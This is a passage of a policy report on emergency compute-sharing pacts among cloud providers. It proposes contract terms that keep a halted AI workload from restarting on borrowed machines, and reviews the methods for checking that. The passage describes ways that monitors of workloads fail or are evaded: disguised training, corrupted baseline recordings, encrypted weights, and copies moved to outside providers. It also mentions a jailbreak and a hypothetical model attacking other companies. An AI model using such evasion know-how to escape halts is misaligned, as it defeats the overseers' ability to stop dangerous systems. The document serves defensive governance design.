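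A pact should not copy the law's rule on missed deadlines. The law treats an arrangement as approved if the commission doesn't decide on it within 60 days, which keeps a slow regulator from blocking a project indefinitely. If a pact also treated silence as approval, a receiving provider could start a halted workload just because the provider that had stopped it was too busy to reply.

The commission could identify everything that might take the wind farm's power by looking at one grid connection. A pact's members would have a harder task, because a workload can be moved over any network connection and restarted in another country, under a provider outside the pact.

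On the other hand, a receiving provider would have to give up much less than Load Two did. To release the wind farm's power, the commission had to stop an entire data centre whose operator had done nothing wrong. A receiving provider would only have to refuse the one workload under a halt, and could keep all its machines running for its own customers and most of the requesting provider's.

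## Checking that a halted workload has not resumed elsewhere

A receiving provider can refuse a halted workload only if it recognises the workload. Before starting anything under a pact, the provider must confirm that the outage is real, that the customer is not under a halt, that the workload is not a halted one under another name, and that the first provider has stopped running it. After the emergency, it must delete the copies it received. The first two checks mostly need good records. The deletion can never be fully verified, because nobody can prove that an ordinary file is gone.

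### Whether the outage is real

The requesting provider could send an outage notice with a signature that its software computes from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key could check who sent the notice and whether anyone had altered it. The check takes a fraction of a second and is very reliable, as long as the signature method is sound and the secret key hasn't leaked.

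The signature doesn't show that the notice is true. An engineer might have misread the cause, or a manager might describe a suspension as an outage to please a large customer. The receiving provider can compare the notice with its own test requests to the failed region and with reports from other customers there. If one customer's workloads have stopped while others in the same building are running normally, a fire probably isn't the cause. This comparison doesn't help when a halt and an outage coincide, so the notice would also have to state whether the customer's workload was running normally before the failure.

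Halt notices need signatures even more, because a forged one could keep a hospital's software offline. Each body that a pact authorises to issue halts could register its public key in advance, and providers would ignore notices signed with any other key.

### Whether the customer is under a halt

A halted customer may not ask for help under a pact until months after the halt, so providers need a shared list to search. The payment industry has kept one for decades. Merchants accept cards through a bank or similar company called an acquirer, and a merchant that one acquirer had dropped for fraud could otherwise sign up with another the next day. The list is called MATCH, short for Mastercard Alert To Control High-risk Merchants. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) sets out how it works:

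| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who enters a merchant? | The acquirer whose contract with it is ending, within five days, if any of 11 reasons applies, such as fraud, illegal transactions or insolvency |
| Who must check? | Every acquirer, before signing up a merchant |
| What follows a match? | The acquirer confirms that it has the right merchant, then decides whether to accept it |
| What if the entry comes later? | The system alerts acquirers that searched for the merchant in the past 365 days |
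| How long does an entry last? | Five years, after which the system deletes it |
| How can a merchant contest it? | By asking the acquirer that made the entry, which has 30 days to reply |

The search compares names, addresses, telephone numbers, tax numbers and websites, and covers up to five owners of each merchant. It also finds names that sound alike, such as "Easy" and "EZ". A similar search could link a new cloud customer to the people behind a halted one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds customer identification technically straightforward at a single provider but hard to coordinate between providers, since a customer refused by one can split its work among others. A shared list would partly solve this problem.

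Several of MATCH's rules would suit halts badly. Its five-day deadline for listing a merchant is far too long, and deleting entries after five years could let a model run again while it was still dangerous. MATCH also lets any acquirer accept a listed merchant. Under a similar rule, one willing compute provider could undo the others' refusals, as SkySilk did by hosting Parler. MATCH's alerts about merchants listed after an acquirer has checked them would be worth copying if they arrived immediately and covered workloads that were already running.

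The payment industry's experience also shows that a wrong entry can be hard to correct. Mastercard (2025) explains in its privacy notice for MATCH that it stores and shares the entries, while acquirers are responsible for their accuracy. So a merchant that wants its entry corrected or removed usually has to persuade the acquirer that listed it. Under the rules, Mastercard may remove an entry if the acquirer reports a mistake, or if a merchant listed for poor data security has since met the required standard.

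In a December 2025 article in The Green Sheet, a trade magazine, payments consultant Ken Musante described four cases of merchants being wrongly listed. In one, a payment processor froze two accounts by mistake and later restored them, but the merchant stayed on the list. In another, an acquirer dropped a merchant because of a public controversy and listed it for fraud, although there had been none. Both acquirers eventually withdrew their entries, but Musante says removals are still rare.

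A list of halts could go wrong in the same ways. A provider might restore a customer's service and forget to clear the entry, or it might suspend a customer over bad publicity and record that as a halt. So appeals would have to go to someone other than the provider that made the entry.

The list would be sensitive, because an entry could ruin a company or reveal to competitors that its newest model had problems. Users search MATCH for particular merchants, and a list of halts could work the same way instead of circulating in full.

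### Whether the workload is the halted one

A list of customers won't catch a halted model submitted under an unlisted name. The best check for that is to compare hashes of the model's weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, commonly 64 characters long, and two different files practically never produce the same code. A halt notice could include the codes for a model's files instead of the weights themselves, and the receiving provider could compare them with the codes for the files a customer asked it to run.

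Reading a terabyte at two gigabytes per second takes a little over eight minutes. The provider could do this for a standby copy when the customer first stored the weights, to avoid a delay in an emergency. A match is close to proof that the model is the halted one. A failed match is much weaker evidence that the model is a different one, because changing a single weight changes the code. The provider also can't make a useful comparison if the customer has encrypted the files.

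Looser fingerprints can recognise a model that has changed. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compares statistical patterns in part of each model's weights. The patterns for Llama-3.1-70B and a version that Nvidia had trained further were nearly identical. The method may not work on models with fewer than a billion weights. *FNF* (2026) compares models' internal activity instead, and is meant to recognise a copied model even if someone has altered its structure. However, many harmless models descend from the same few published ones, so if the halted model were a modified Llama, a test for shared ancestry could also flag its harmless relatives.

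A provider that can't read a model's weights can still test the model by prompting it. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, prompted 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. Models differ in the answers they give most often, so the pattern of answers helps to identify them. Collecting about 326,000 answers cost less than $35. The full set of prompts gave an equal error rate of 7.3 percent, meaning that the test could be set to reject 7.3 percent of true matches and accept 7.3 percent of false ones. A quicker version with about 120 prompts had an equal error rate of 10.6 percent. The way a provider runs a model may also affect the result. In 10 of 34 comparisons between providers that claimed to serve the same model, the answers differed so much that they could have come from different models, though some of these providers may in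 fact have been serving different models.

Confirming what a customer says it is running can be easier than searching for a halted model. *DiFR* (2025) checks that answers came from a declared model by replaying a sample of the questions on a trusted copy. A customer could use this method to support its claim that it is running a particular published model, and the provider wouldn't need to know anything about the halted model. For an unpublished model, the provider would first need a trusted copy from the developer.

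### What usage and power data can show

Chips use electricity and memory differently when training a model than when serving one. Three studies from 2026 used these differences to recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine routine readings from Nvidia chips once a second, including temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to a chip's power cables and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work.

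Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also measured current, but gave his detection software recordings of only the permitted work and had it flag whatever looked different.

| Study | Data | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine models of chip | 98.9 percent of training runs | 3.06 percent of other runs |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings on one chip | 97 percent sorted correctly into training, inference and other work | Part of the 3 percent sorted wrongly |
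| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one chip | At least 99.9 percent of five-second periods of training | 0.6 percent while generating answers, 0.1 percent while idle |

The first two studies also found that detection can fall considerably when an operator disguises training. Kimpson's method held up against the disguises he tried, but he used a very small model, and the method depends on a complete and uncorrupted recording of the permitted work. If the recording omits a kind of permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms that make the mistake obvious, but if someone has corrupted the recording, the monitor may miss training without any sign of a fault.

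Small error rates also add up in a large data centre. When Kimpson's software monitored one chip continuously, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise about 19 false alarms a minute.

The methods in all three studies can distinguish training from other work but not one model from another, which is a more basic limit for a compute-sharing pact. A halted chatbot running under a new name would probably look like any other chatbot. The methods are more useful when a halt covers only training, or when a customer has promised to do nothing but serve a finished model. Kimpson's approach might also suit workloads that a provider has reviewed in advance. For example, the provider could record how a hospital's software behaves during a test and check in an emergency that it still behaves the same way, though nobody appears to have tried this.

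A receiving provider can generally trust routine readings about a customer because it controls the machines that report them, but an outside authority checking the provider can't rely on them in the same way. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore favour adding an auditor-owned probe, which would require physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

### What a chip can report about itself

Hardware attestation is a chip's signed report of what it is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result. A remote party can trace the signature back to the manufacturer before trusting the machine. Attestation is part of confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data and model weights in use so that the cloud provider can't read them. On recent Nvidia systems,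 this protection also covers the links between chips.

This could settle much of the conflict between checking workloads and keeping them confidential. A bank's data would stay secret, and the receiving provider would still learn that the bank was running software the provider had approved. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion weights and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. But if the provider didn't require a report, the same encryption would hide a halted model from it.

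An attestation report on the software loaded at launch may not cover weights that the software loads later. *PAL*M* (2026) aims to extend attestation to the properties of large generative models, but it doesn't address physical attacks on the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that the cloud provider must still be trusted to prevent those attacks. Attestation therefore gives better evidence to an honest receiving provider checking its customer than to an outside authority checking a provider it distrusts.

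### Why a flag should lead to human review

Suppose providers in a pact receive 10,000 transfer requests in a year, and 5 of them are for halted workloads. They use a test that catches 90 percent of halted workloads and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halted workloads | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Other workloads | About 100 | About 9,895 | 9,995 |
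| All requests | About 104 | About 9,896 | 10,000 |

The test flags about 104 requests, of which only 4 or 5 are halted workloads. It rarely flags any given harmless workload, but harmless workloads outnumber halted ones by almost 2,000 to 1. Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent would produce about 306 false flags, and Bruckner's 7.3 percent would produce about 730.

Software that refused every flagged request would turn away about 100 harmless customers during an emergency, perhaps including a hospital, while software that ignored the flags would let all 5 halted workloads start. A human reviewer can call the requesting provider, look up the company's owners or ask the customer for a trusted copy of its model. At 20 minutes each, 104 reviews would take about 35 hours over the year. But one large outage could bring hundreds of requests in an evening, so reviewers would have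 to start with the most urgently needed services.

Requiring flags from two tests would shorten the queue. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag about 4 halted workloads and 1 harmless one. But the share of halted workloads caught would fall from 90 to 81 percent. Two tests that both relied on power readings might make the same mistakes, so a test of power readings would be better paired with a test of the model's answers.

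A signed halt notice that names the customer, or an exact match with a halted model's files, is much stronger evidence than a statistical flag. With either one, the provider's software could block the request immediately and leave any appeal to a person.

### Whether the first provider has stopped it

A workload can run in two places at once. If a failure cuts a data centre off from the internet but leaves its machines on, the receiving provider may start a second copy while the first is still working. The halt must also be complete at the provider that announced it, which might have closed one account and overlooked another.

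The first provider could sign a statement that it had stopped the workload and back up the statement with billing records, which show when a customer stopped using chips. Ansari rates such records as ready to use, but they cover only one provider's machines. Microsoft relied on similar business records to investigate Unit 8200. In a severe outage, the first provider might not be able to produce records until its systems recovered.

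If an authority doubted the provider, it could measure the building's power use. In large training runs, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for following this cycle as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator wasn't hiding anything, the method caught at least 96 percent of training runs in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. That rate would mean about three false alarms a day at each site, though combining a day's observations can reduce it.

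The data came from a simulated data centre, and other equipment with a similar cycle can trigger the alarm. A whole-building meter also wouldn't detect 16 chips serving one copy of a halted model.

Another approach is to account for everything else the chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this as compute accounting. An operator produces verified records of all its workloads and shows that together they used the data centre's full capacity, leaving none for a forbidden workload. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day, and a halted model that resumed on 16 chips would use 384 of them, or 0.16 percent. The accounts could rule this out only if their margin of error were smaller than that. Ruling out a training run that used half the chips would be much easier.

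In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent sources of evidence: chip security features, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They designed the system to monitor thousands of chips working for months. The three sources that rely on people need relatively little preparation. The technical ones can probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress.

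Physical inspection needs no new technology. An inspector can confirm that a provider has switched off or removed particular servers. But if the servers are still running for other customers, the inspector can't tell which models they hold by looking at them. An employee of the provider might know, which is a good reason to protect staff who report that a halted model is still running.

### Whether the borrowed copies are gone

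When a customer returns to its usual provider after an outage, the provider that hosted its workload during the outage may still have the customer's model weights and data, along with backups that its systems made automatically. If an authority later halts the model, someone could restart it from those copies.

The receiving provider can delete the files and sign a statement saying so, but it can't prove that no copy remains. As Chung, Huang and colleagues explain in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026), proof of deletion is impossible for ordinary data because it can be copied any number of times. An auditor who finds one disk empty can't rule out copies on others. The paper's schemes do allow proof, but they rely on storing information in quantum states, which generally can't be copied, so they don't help with weights on ordinary disks.

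A provider can reduce the problem by never holding a readable copy of the weights. The customer could encrypt them before sending them, and release the key only to chips whose attestation reports it had checked. Destroying the key afterwards would make every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups, but the customer would have to be sure that nobody had kept the key. An authority imposing a halt would also have to deal with the key that the customer would normally keep for its own use.

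*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. An auditor could later demand the data behind a particular fingerprint and have a secure facility check it. If the equipment had been installed before the emergency, it could help show whether anyone had sent the model's weights elsewhere. However, it would cover only the cables it was attached to, and it wouldn't show how many copies remained inside the building.

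Checking that nobody is using a copy may be more realistic than checking that none exists. *ZK-APEX* (2025) takes this approach with models on customers' own devices. The device proves mathematically that it has changed its model as instructed, and any later use must refer to the changed version. The paper does not cover physically deleting the old copy, which may remain on the device. A pact could similarly require providers to check a workload's fingerprint every time it started, so that a leftover copy of a halted model wouldn't run on their machines. This check would not stop a copy that had reached a provider outside the pact.

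Deletion can also be the wrong response. If a fire or drone strike destroyed the first data centre, the copy on borrowed compute might be the only one left, and deleting it would make a temporary halt permanent. In that case, the receiving provider would have to keep the weights encrypted, without access to the key, until someone with authority over the halt decided what to do with them.

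## Terms for a pact that respects a halt

A receiving provider that finds a workload on a list of halts still needs to know whether its contract lets it refuse. The large clouds have no public compute-sharing pact whose wording it could check. This report proposes the eight terms below, each of which copies or corrects a rule from an earlier case.

| Term | Case behind it |
|---|---|
| Members don't help where a halt applies | Grid operators may refuse help that would break the law |
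| The requesting provider uses its own measures first | Grid operators must do so before a neighbour has to help them |
| Members honour a disputed halt during its review | Grid coordinators must act as though a disputed emergency exists |
| Every transfer request states its cause | Amazon's health checks can't tell a halt from a fire |
| Halts reach affiliates and successors | The Texas order binds future owners of the data centres |
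| Help ends on a set date | Texas sets no return date for customers moved to another grid |
| Members register important workloads in advance | Texas utilities cut off gas facilities that nobody had registered |
| Members hold drills and keep logs | Grid operators must test their systems and record their actions |

### Wording for the main clauses

The legal exception in the grid rules lets an operator refuse to help, but doesn't forbid it to help. A pact needs a ban as well as an excuse:

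> A member must not start or continue a workload under a binding halt. Refusing or stopping that workload does not breach this agreement.

The second clause limits how many workloads change hands:

> Before asking for help, a member must use its own spare machines in other regions and pause its own interruptible work.

After the Gulf strikes, Amazon urged customers to move to its other regions. A workload that moves between two of Amazon's regions stays with a company that knows its history, so a halt is more likely to remain in force after the move.

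Requests that do go to another company need an explanation:

> Every request must state why the workload stopped, whether it was running normally beforehand, and whether anyone has halted or suspended it. A member that does not know must say so.

After a fire, one statement could cover a whole data centre and list the exceptions. A person would review any request that gave the cause as unknown. Providers would also have to change their customer contracts so that confidentiality didn't prevent them from answering.

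The clause on affiliates has to follow the workload without punishing everyone connected with it:

> A halt covers the named workload, its copies and modified versions, and anyone who runs them, including companies under common ownership and later buyers.

A sister company could therefore keep its payroll software running, but not the halted model.

Help would last 30 days. A customer that needed longer, as many did in the Gulf, would have to sign an ordinary contract and go through the usual identity checks. Registration would record the customer's owners, the codes for its model files, its priority and the other services it depends on.

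A pact could also base its timetable for drills on the grid rules. Under its transmission standard, NERC requires control centres to test the backup for their data links at least every 90 days, and to start repairs within two hours if a test fails. Operators must also tell their neighbours when monitoring or communication equipment is down for 30 minutes or more. Members of a pact could issue a halt for a harmless test workload every 90 days and confirm that every other member stopped it. A member that lost its connection to the list of halts would need to warn the others within a minute or two, because standby software could start a workload long before 30 minutes had passed.

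### Halts that bind every member, and suspensions that don't

The pact has to define a binding halt narrowly, so that an unpaid bill at one provider can't shut a customer out of all the others:

> A halt binds all members only if whoever issues it identifies the workload and gives evidence that running it anywhere would risk serious harm, or if a public authority has ordered the workload stopped as dangerous or unlawful. Unpaid bills, contract disputes and bad publicity are not grounds for a halt.

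Under this clause, Amazon's suspension of Parler would not have bound anyone else. Microsoft's suspension of Unit 8200 would have bound others only if a court or regulator had ordered the unit's archive taken offline. People who think Microsoft was right may find the clause too weak, but the alternative is to let one company's reading of its own terms of service bind its competitors.

The members also have to agree on who can issue a binding halt. Each possible issuer has a different weakness:

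| Issuer | Time needed | Who must obey | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public authority | Hours to months | Every provider in its territory, whether a member or not | It may act for political reasons, and has little power abroad |
| One provider | Minutes | Members, by contract | It may misjudge the danger or have a commercial motive |
| Joint body | Hours to days | Members, by contract | It needs evidence from others, and raises problems of competition law |

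A provider can act fastest, but its interests may conflict with its customer's. The American order of June 2026 followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and also sells its own. Nothing suggests that the researchers acted in bad faith, but customers would worry if a company in that position could shut them out of every cloud indefinitely.

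The best arrangement is probably to let a provider start a halt and make someone else decide whether it continues:

> A provider's halt binds all members for 72 hours, whether or not they agree. It then expires unless the review panel has confirmed it.

The panel would consist of people who don't work for any member, with enough on call to meet at a weekend. The 72-hour limit is a judgement. A shorter limit would encourage the customer to stall, while a longer one would increase the harm from a mistaken halt. If a halt expired because the panel had failed to meet, the workload still wouldn't start until a named person at the receiving provider approved it.

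A public authority's order would bind members in its territory until the authority or a court lifted it. Members elsewhere would treat the order as a provider's halt and honour it for 72 hours while the panel looked at the evidence. Only orders concerning a dangerous workload would qualify. A sanctions order against a European ministry concerns the customer, so the pact would let European members keep serving the ministry, though American members would still have to obey the sanctions.

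The panel would need criteria for judging danger. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft criteria for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The panel could also apply the first two criteria to a halted model. The draft doesn't cover models that act against their developer's wishes, so the panel would have to write its own test for that.

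### Sharing out the spare machines

Suppose a provider fails and leaves 100 units of demand, where a unit is some fixed number of chips. Critical services need 30 units, ordinary services 40, training runs 20 and a halted model 10. The receiving provider first removes the halted model from the queue. It then serves the other groups in order:

| Workload | Demand | With 75 spare units | With 110 spare units | With 110 spare units, if the halted model is only ranked last |
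|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical services | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Ordinary services | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Training | 20 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Halted model | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Idle | | 0 | 20 | 10 |

With 75 spare units, ranking the halted model last would produce the same result as excluding it, because the chips run out before its turn. It would start to run only with more than 90 spare units. Software that fails to exclude the halted model could therefore pass a drill held during a shortage, so members should also test when there are enough spare chips for that model to run.

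Leaving 20 units idle during an emergency will look wasteful, and a manager may want to run the halted model on them. The receiving provider can instead give those units to its own customers or return them to its reserve.

The 5 units left for training in the smaller case may not be much use either. A run that can't work on a quarter of its usual chips should wait at its last checkpoint and let a smaller run use the chips. If there were fewer than 30 spare units, the provider would have to choose among critical services, and it would need the registered dependencies to avoid cutting off a login service that a hospital's software relies on.

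### Moving users to a permitted model

Most users of a halted model have probably done nothing wrong, and some will need a replacement at once. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June, its error message directed users to Opus 4.8, an earlier Claude model that the order didn't cover. Willison (2026), a software developer, had a program send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The replies changed to this error at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, 4 hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order.

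A person can follow that advice, but a hospital's software might stop working. The error also had the code 404, "not found", which an ordinary health check would count as a failure. Standby software could then have searched for another copy of Fable.

Automatic redirection would avoid both problems. Anthropic adopted it for individual requests when it brought Fable back. If a safety filter blocks a request, Anthropic's system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. A pact could do the same for a whole model:

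1. When a customer registers its software, it names a substitute model and tests the software with it.
2. The halt notice states which models the halt leaves available.
3. The receiving provider checks that the substitute isn't a modified copy of the halted model.
4. It redirects requests to the substitute, tells users about the change, and keeps blocking any accounts involved in the misuse.

The substitute needs chips too. If it needs as many as the halted model did and counts as an ordinary service, demand for ordinary services rises from 40 units to 50. With 110 spare units, the pact can still serve everyone and 10 units stay idle. With 75 spare units, critical services take 30, ordinary services get 45 of the 50 they need, and training gets nothing.

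Some users won't be able to switch. A hospital may have approval to read scans with one particular model, and an older model may make mistakes that nobody has tested for. Those users would need a fallback that doesn't depend on AI, such as sending the scans to a radiologist elsewhere.

### Mistaken and political halts

Governments will sometimes halt a model on poor evidence, and a pact that enforced their orders widely would make the damage worse. At the time of the June order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later found in tests that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

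Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the order did lead it to train a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. It is therefore debatable whether the halt was a mistake or a useful warning. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to the model, and the order included no reasons that anyone could have challenged that night.

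Under the proposed terms, a provider's halt would expire after three days unless the panel confirmed it. The panel would have to review a confirmed halt every 90 days and publish as much of its reasoning as it safely could. If the panel missed a review, the halt would stay in force, because letting it lapse could release a dangerous model through an oversight. The pact's members would pay the customer for each day the decision was late.

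A halted customer could appeal to panel members who took no part in the first decision. It would receive the notice and the reasons immediately, and a hearing within the 72 hours. The panel should also be able to lift a halt in stages, as the government did on 26 June when it let Anthropic restore Claude Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations four days before the export controls ended.

A provider that feared owing customers a large sum for every mistaken halt would hesitate to stop an attack. All members could pay into a fund that compensates customers for honest mistakes. A provider that issued a halt recklessly, or to hurt a competitor, would pay the whole cost itself.

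None of this would do much to protect a customer from its own government. A private panel can't overrule an export order, and a contract can't make the Commerce Department pay compensation. The pact could only stop the order from automatically binding members in other countries, and the panel would struggle to do even that if the government said its evidence was secret.

### Competition law

Members of a pact would be competitors who had agreed not to serve a particular customer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law alongside the Justice Department, advises that any company acting on its own may refuse to do business with another, but that an agreement among competitors to refuse may be an illegal boycott, especially if together they have market power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would find it hard to argue that they lack such power.

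American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, which means they won't hear any justification for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause in AI development could be illegal per se because it restricts output.

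Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main American competition statute. A halt on one model restricts output far less than a pause across the industry, but it singles out one customer, which makes boycott law relevant.

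The closest precedent is probably *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1963. The exchange had ordered its members to remove their private telephone wires to a nonmember broker, without giving him notice, reasons or a hearing. The Court held that the exchange had exceeded its power to regulate itself and could not justify what was otherwise an antitrust violation.

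In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the court added that a missing hearing doesn't by itself make an exclusion illegal. It reserved the strictest treatment for groups with market power or control over something competitors need. A pact between the largest cloud providers might well fit that description, so the notice, reasons and quick hearing proposed above would be a legal precaution as well as a matter of fairness.

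Lending machines is easier to defend under antitrust law than refusing to lend them. *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) lists compute-pooling among arrangements that can promote competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists pooled resources among the kinds of cooperation that could reduce catastrophic risks. Competing cloud providers have also discussed emergencies lawfully. When Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined insurers to study the risk of cloud failures, the Carnegie Endowment had legal advisers check that the work complied with antitrust law.

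The members could set up the pact in ways that reduce the remaining risk. Felstead points out that companies obeying a statute are not conspiring, which is a good reason to prefer halts ordered by a public authority. He also considers separate contracts with a common auditor more defensible than a direct agreement between competitors, though not free of risk. Each provider could therefore sign with the review panel's organisation instead of with the other providers.

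If lawyers still objected, the members could agree only that a halted workload loses its right to emergency help. Each provider could still decide alone whether to accept the customer through its normal sign-up process. The members would then only be defining the help they had promised one another. A willing host such as SkySilk could still accept the customer, but the halt would be no weaker than it would have been without the pact.

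#### Sharing information about halts

Halt notices raise a separate problem, because competitors can use shared information to coordinate prices or output. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, proposes that sharing should be presumed lawful if the information is not strategic, is old enough, and doesn't identify individual companies. A halt notice would fail the last two tests, because it has to be current and name a customer or model. But it can leave out strategic information, such as what the customer pays, how many chips it has reserved or when it plans to release its next model, because other providers only need to know which workload is dangerous and why. The notices should go to security staff, not sales staff.

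There is little official guidance, and the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how the government handled a similar fear about cybersecurity. The agencies stated in 2014 that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, and Congress wrote a protection into law the next year. That law does not cover the newer risks from AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Congress renewed it in February 2026 only through September, so a pact's lawyers would have to check whether it was still in force.

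The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill introduced that July, would go further by protecting companies that exchange information or assistance to deal with listed AI security risks. These include offensive cyber weapons and AI that substantially reduces people's ability to control it or shut it down. The bill would also protect agreements to limit the deployment or use of AI, provided the companies first notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

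Several details matter for a pact:

- The protection for sharing information doesn't permit boycotts, so members would have to rely on the separate protection for agreed limits when they jointly refused a workload.
- The limits must serve almost no purpose other than security. A pact that also enforced unpaid bills could lose its protection.
- Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith.
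- The Justice Department could still seek an injunction if the agreement was likely to increase the risks overall.

A halt that has to take effect in seconds leaves little time for the required advance notice. Software could send the department a notice just before the other members acted. Members might also file one general notice when they set up the pact, but the bill is unclear about whether that would be specific enough.

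Just Security's article supports the bill, and its writers helped develop the proposal. They argue that agency guidance would not be enough because it can't prevent private lawsuits. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four subscribers to AI services filed such a lawsuit against the four companies in September 2026, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow development. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

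An antitrust exemption looks unlikely soon. When AI companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and exemptions. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to give the companies an exemption.

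Antitrust experts are mostly against an exemption too, but many would welcome guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of specialists by a business lobby, quotes one who warned of a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The same expert suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. These letters often take months, which is too slow for researchers who have just discovered a dangerous flaw. The delay should be acceptable for a standing pact, whose members could wait for the letter before signing.

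### Delay to critical services

A hospital whose software has failed can't wait for a panel, and under these terms it usually wouldn't have to. Because the hospital had already registered, the receiving provider's software would only have to spend about a second checking the request against the list of halts before starting the workload. If a statistical flag came up, such as an unusual pattern of power use, a reviewer would examine the case while the hospital's software kept running.

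The members also need a rule for when the list is unavailable. Each member could keep a local copy of the codes for halted models' files, which reveal almost nothing to anyone who doesn't have the files. If a provider couldn't reach the list, it would check its local copy, start registered critical services and make other large AI workloads wait. An attacker who took down the list would then gain little unless the halted model was also registered as a critical service and its files had changed.

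The delay would fall mainly on customers who hadn't registered. A small clinic might not know about the pact, so providers would have to look for such customers, as Texas now does with critical gas facilities, instead of waiting for them to apply.

### Providers outside the pact

A pact binds only the companies that sign it, and one small host, SkySilk, was enough to bring Parler back. Members could narrow this gap by requiring resellers who rent their machines to follow the same terms. That requirement would have covered SkySilk if OVHcloud had been a member, but it wouldn't cover an independent provider with its own building and chips.

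Refusing all business with outsiders until they join would look much more like an illegal boycott than refusing one dangerous workload. It would be safer to keep membership open on equal terms and set fees that a small provider can afford. A public authority could also bind outsiders in its territory, which no private body can do.

Providers outside the pact are more likely to have enough chips to run a finished model than to carry out a large training run. The customer could have gone to one of them even without a pact, so this gap limits what the terms can achieve but doesn't make the pact more dangerous.

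### A halt issued during a real outage

The hardest case for these terms is a genuine outage in which someone discovers the danger only after the workload has moved. Suppose the halted model in the earlier example isn't yet under a halt when the first provider's data centre catches fire, and the receiving provider has 110 spare units:

| Time | Event | Units in use | Units idle |
|---|---|---|---|
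| 14:00 | A fire stops the data centre. The provider runs out of spare machines of its own and asks for 100 units | 0 | 110 |
| 14:10 | The list shows no halts, so every workload starts, including the model | 100 | 10 |
| 14:40 | The first provider's staff find in surviving logs that the model was attacking other companies, and issue a halt | 100 | 10 |
| 14:41 | The receiving provider's software stops the model and keeps its saved state encrypted | 90 | 20 |
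| 15:00 | The model's lawful users move to a permitted substitute | 100 | 10 |

The panel would then have until 14:40 three days later to hear the customer and decide. The other 90 units of work would continue during that time. The request for help, though truthful, would not be grounds for letting the model stay.

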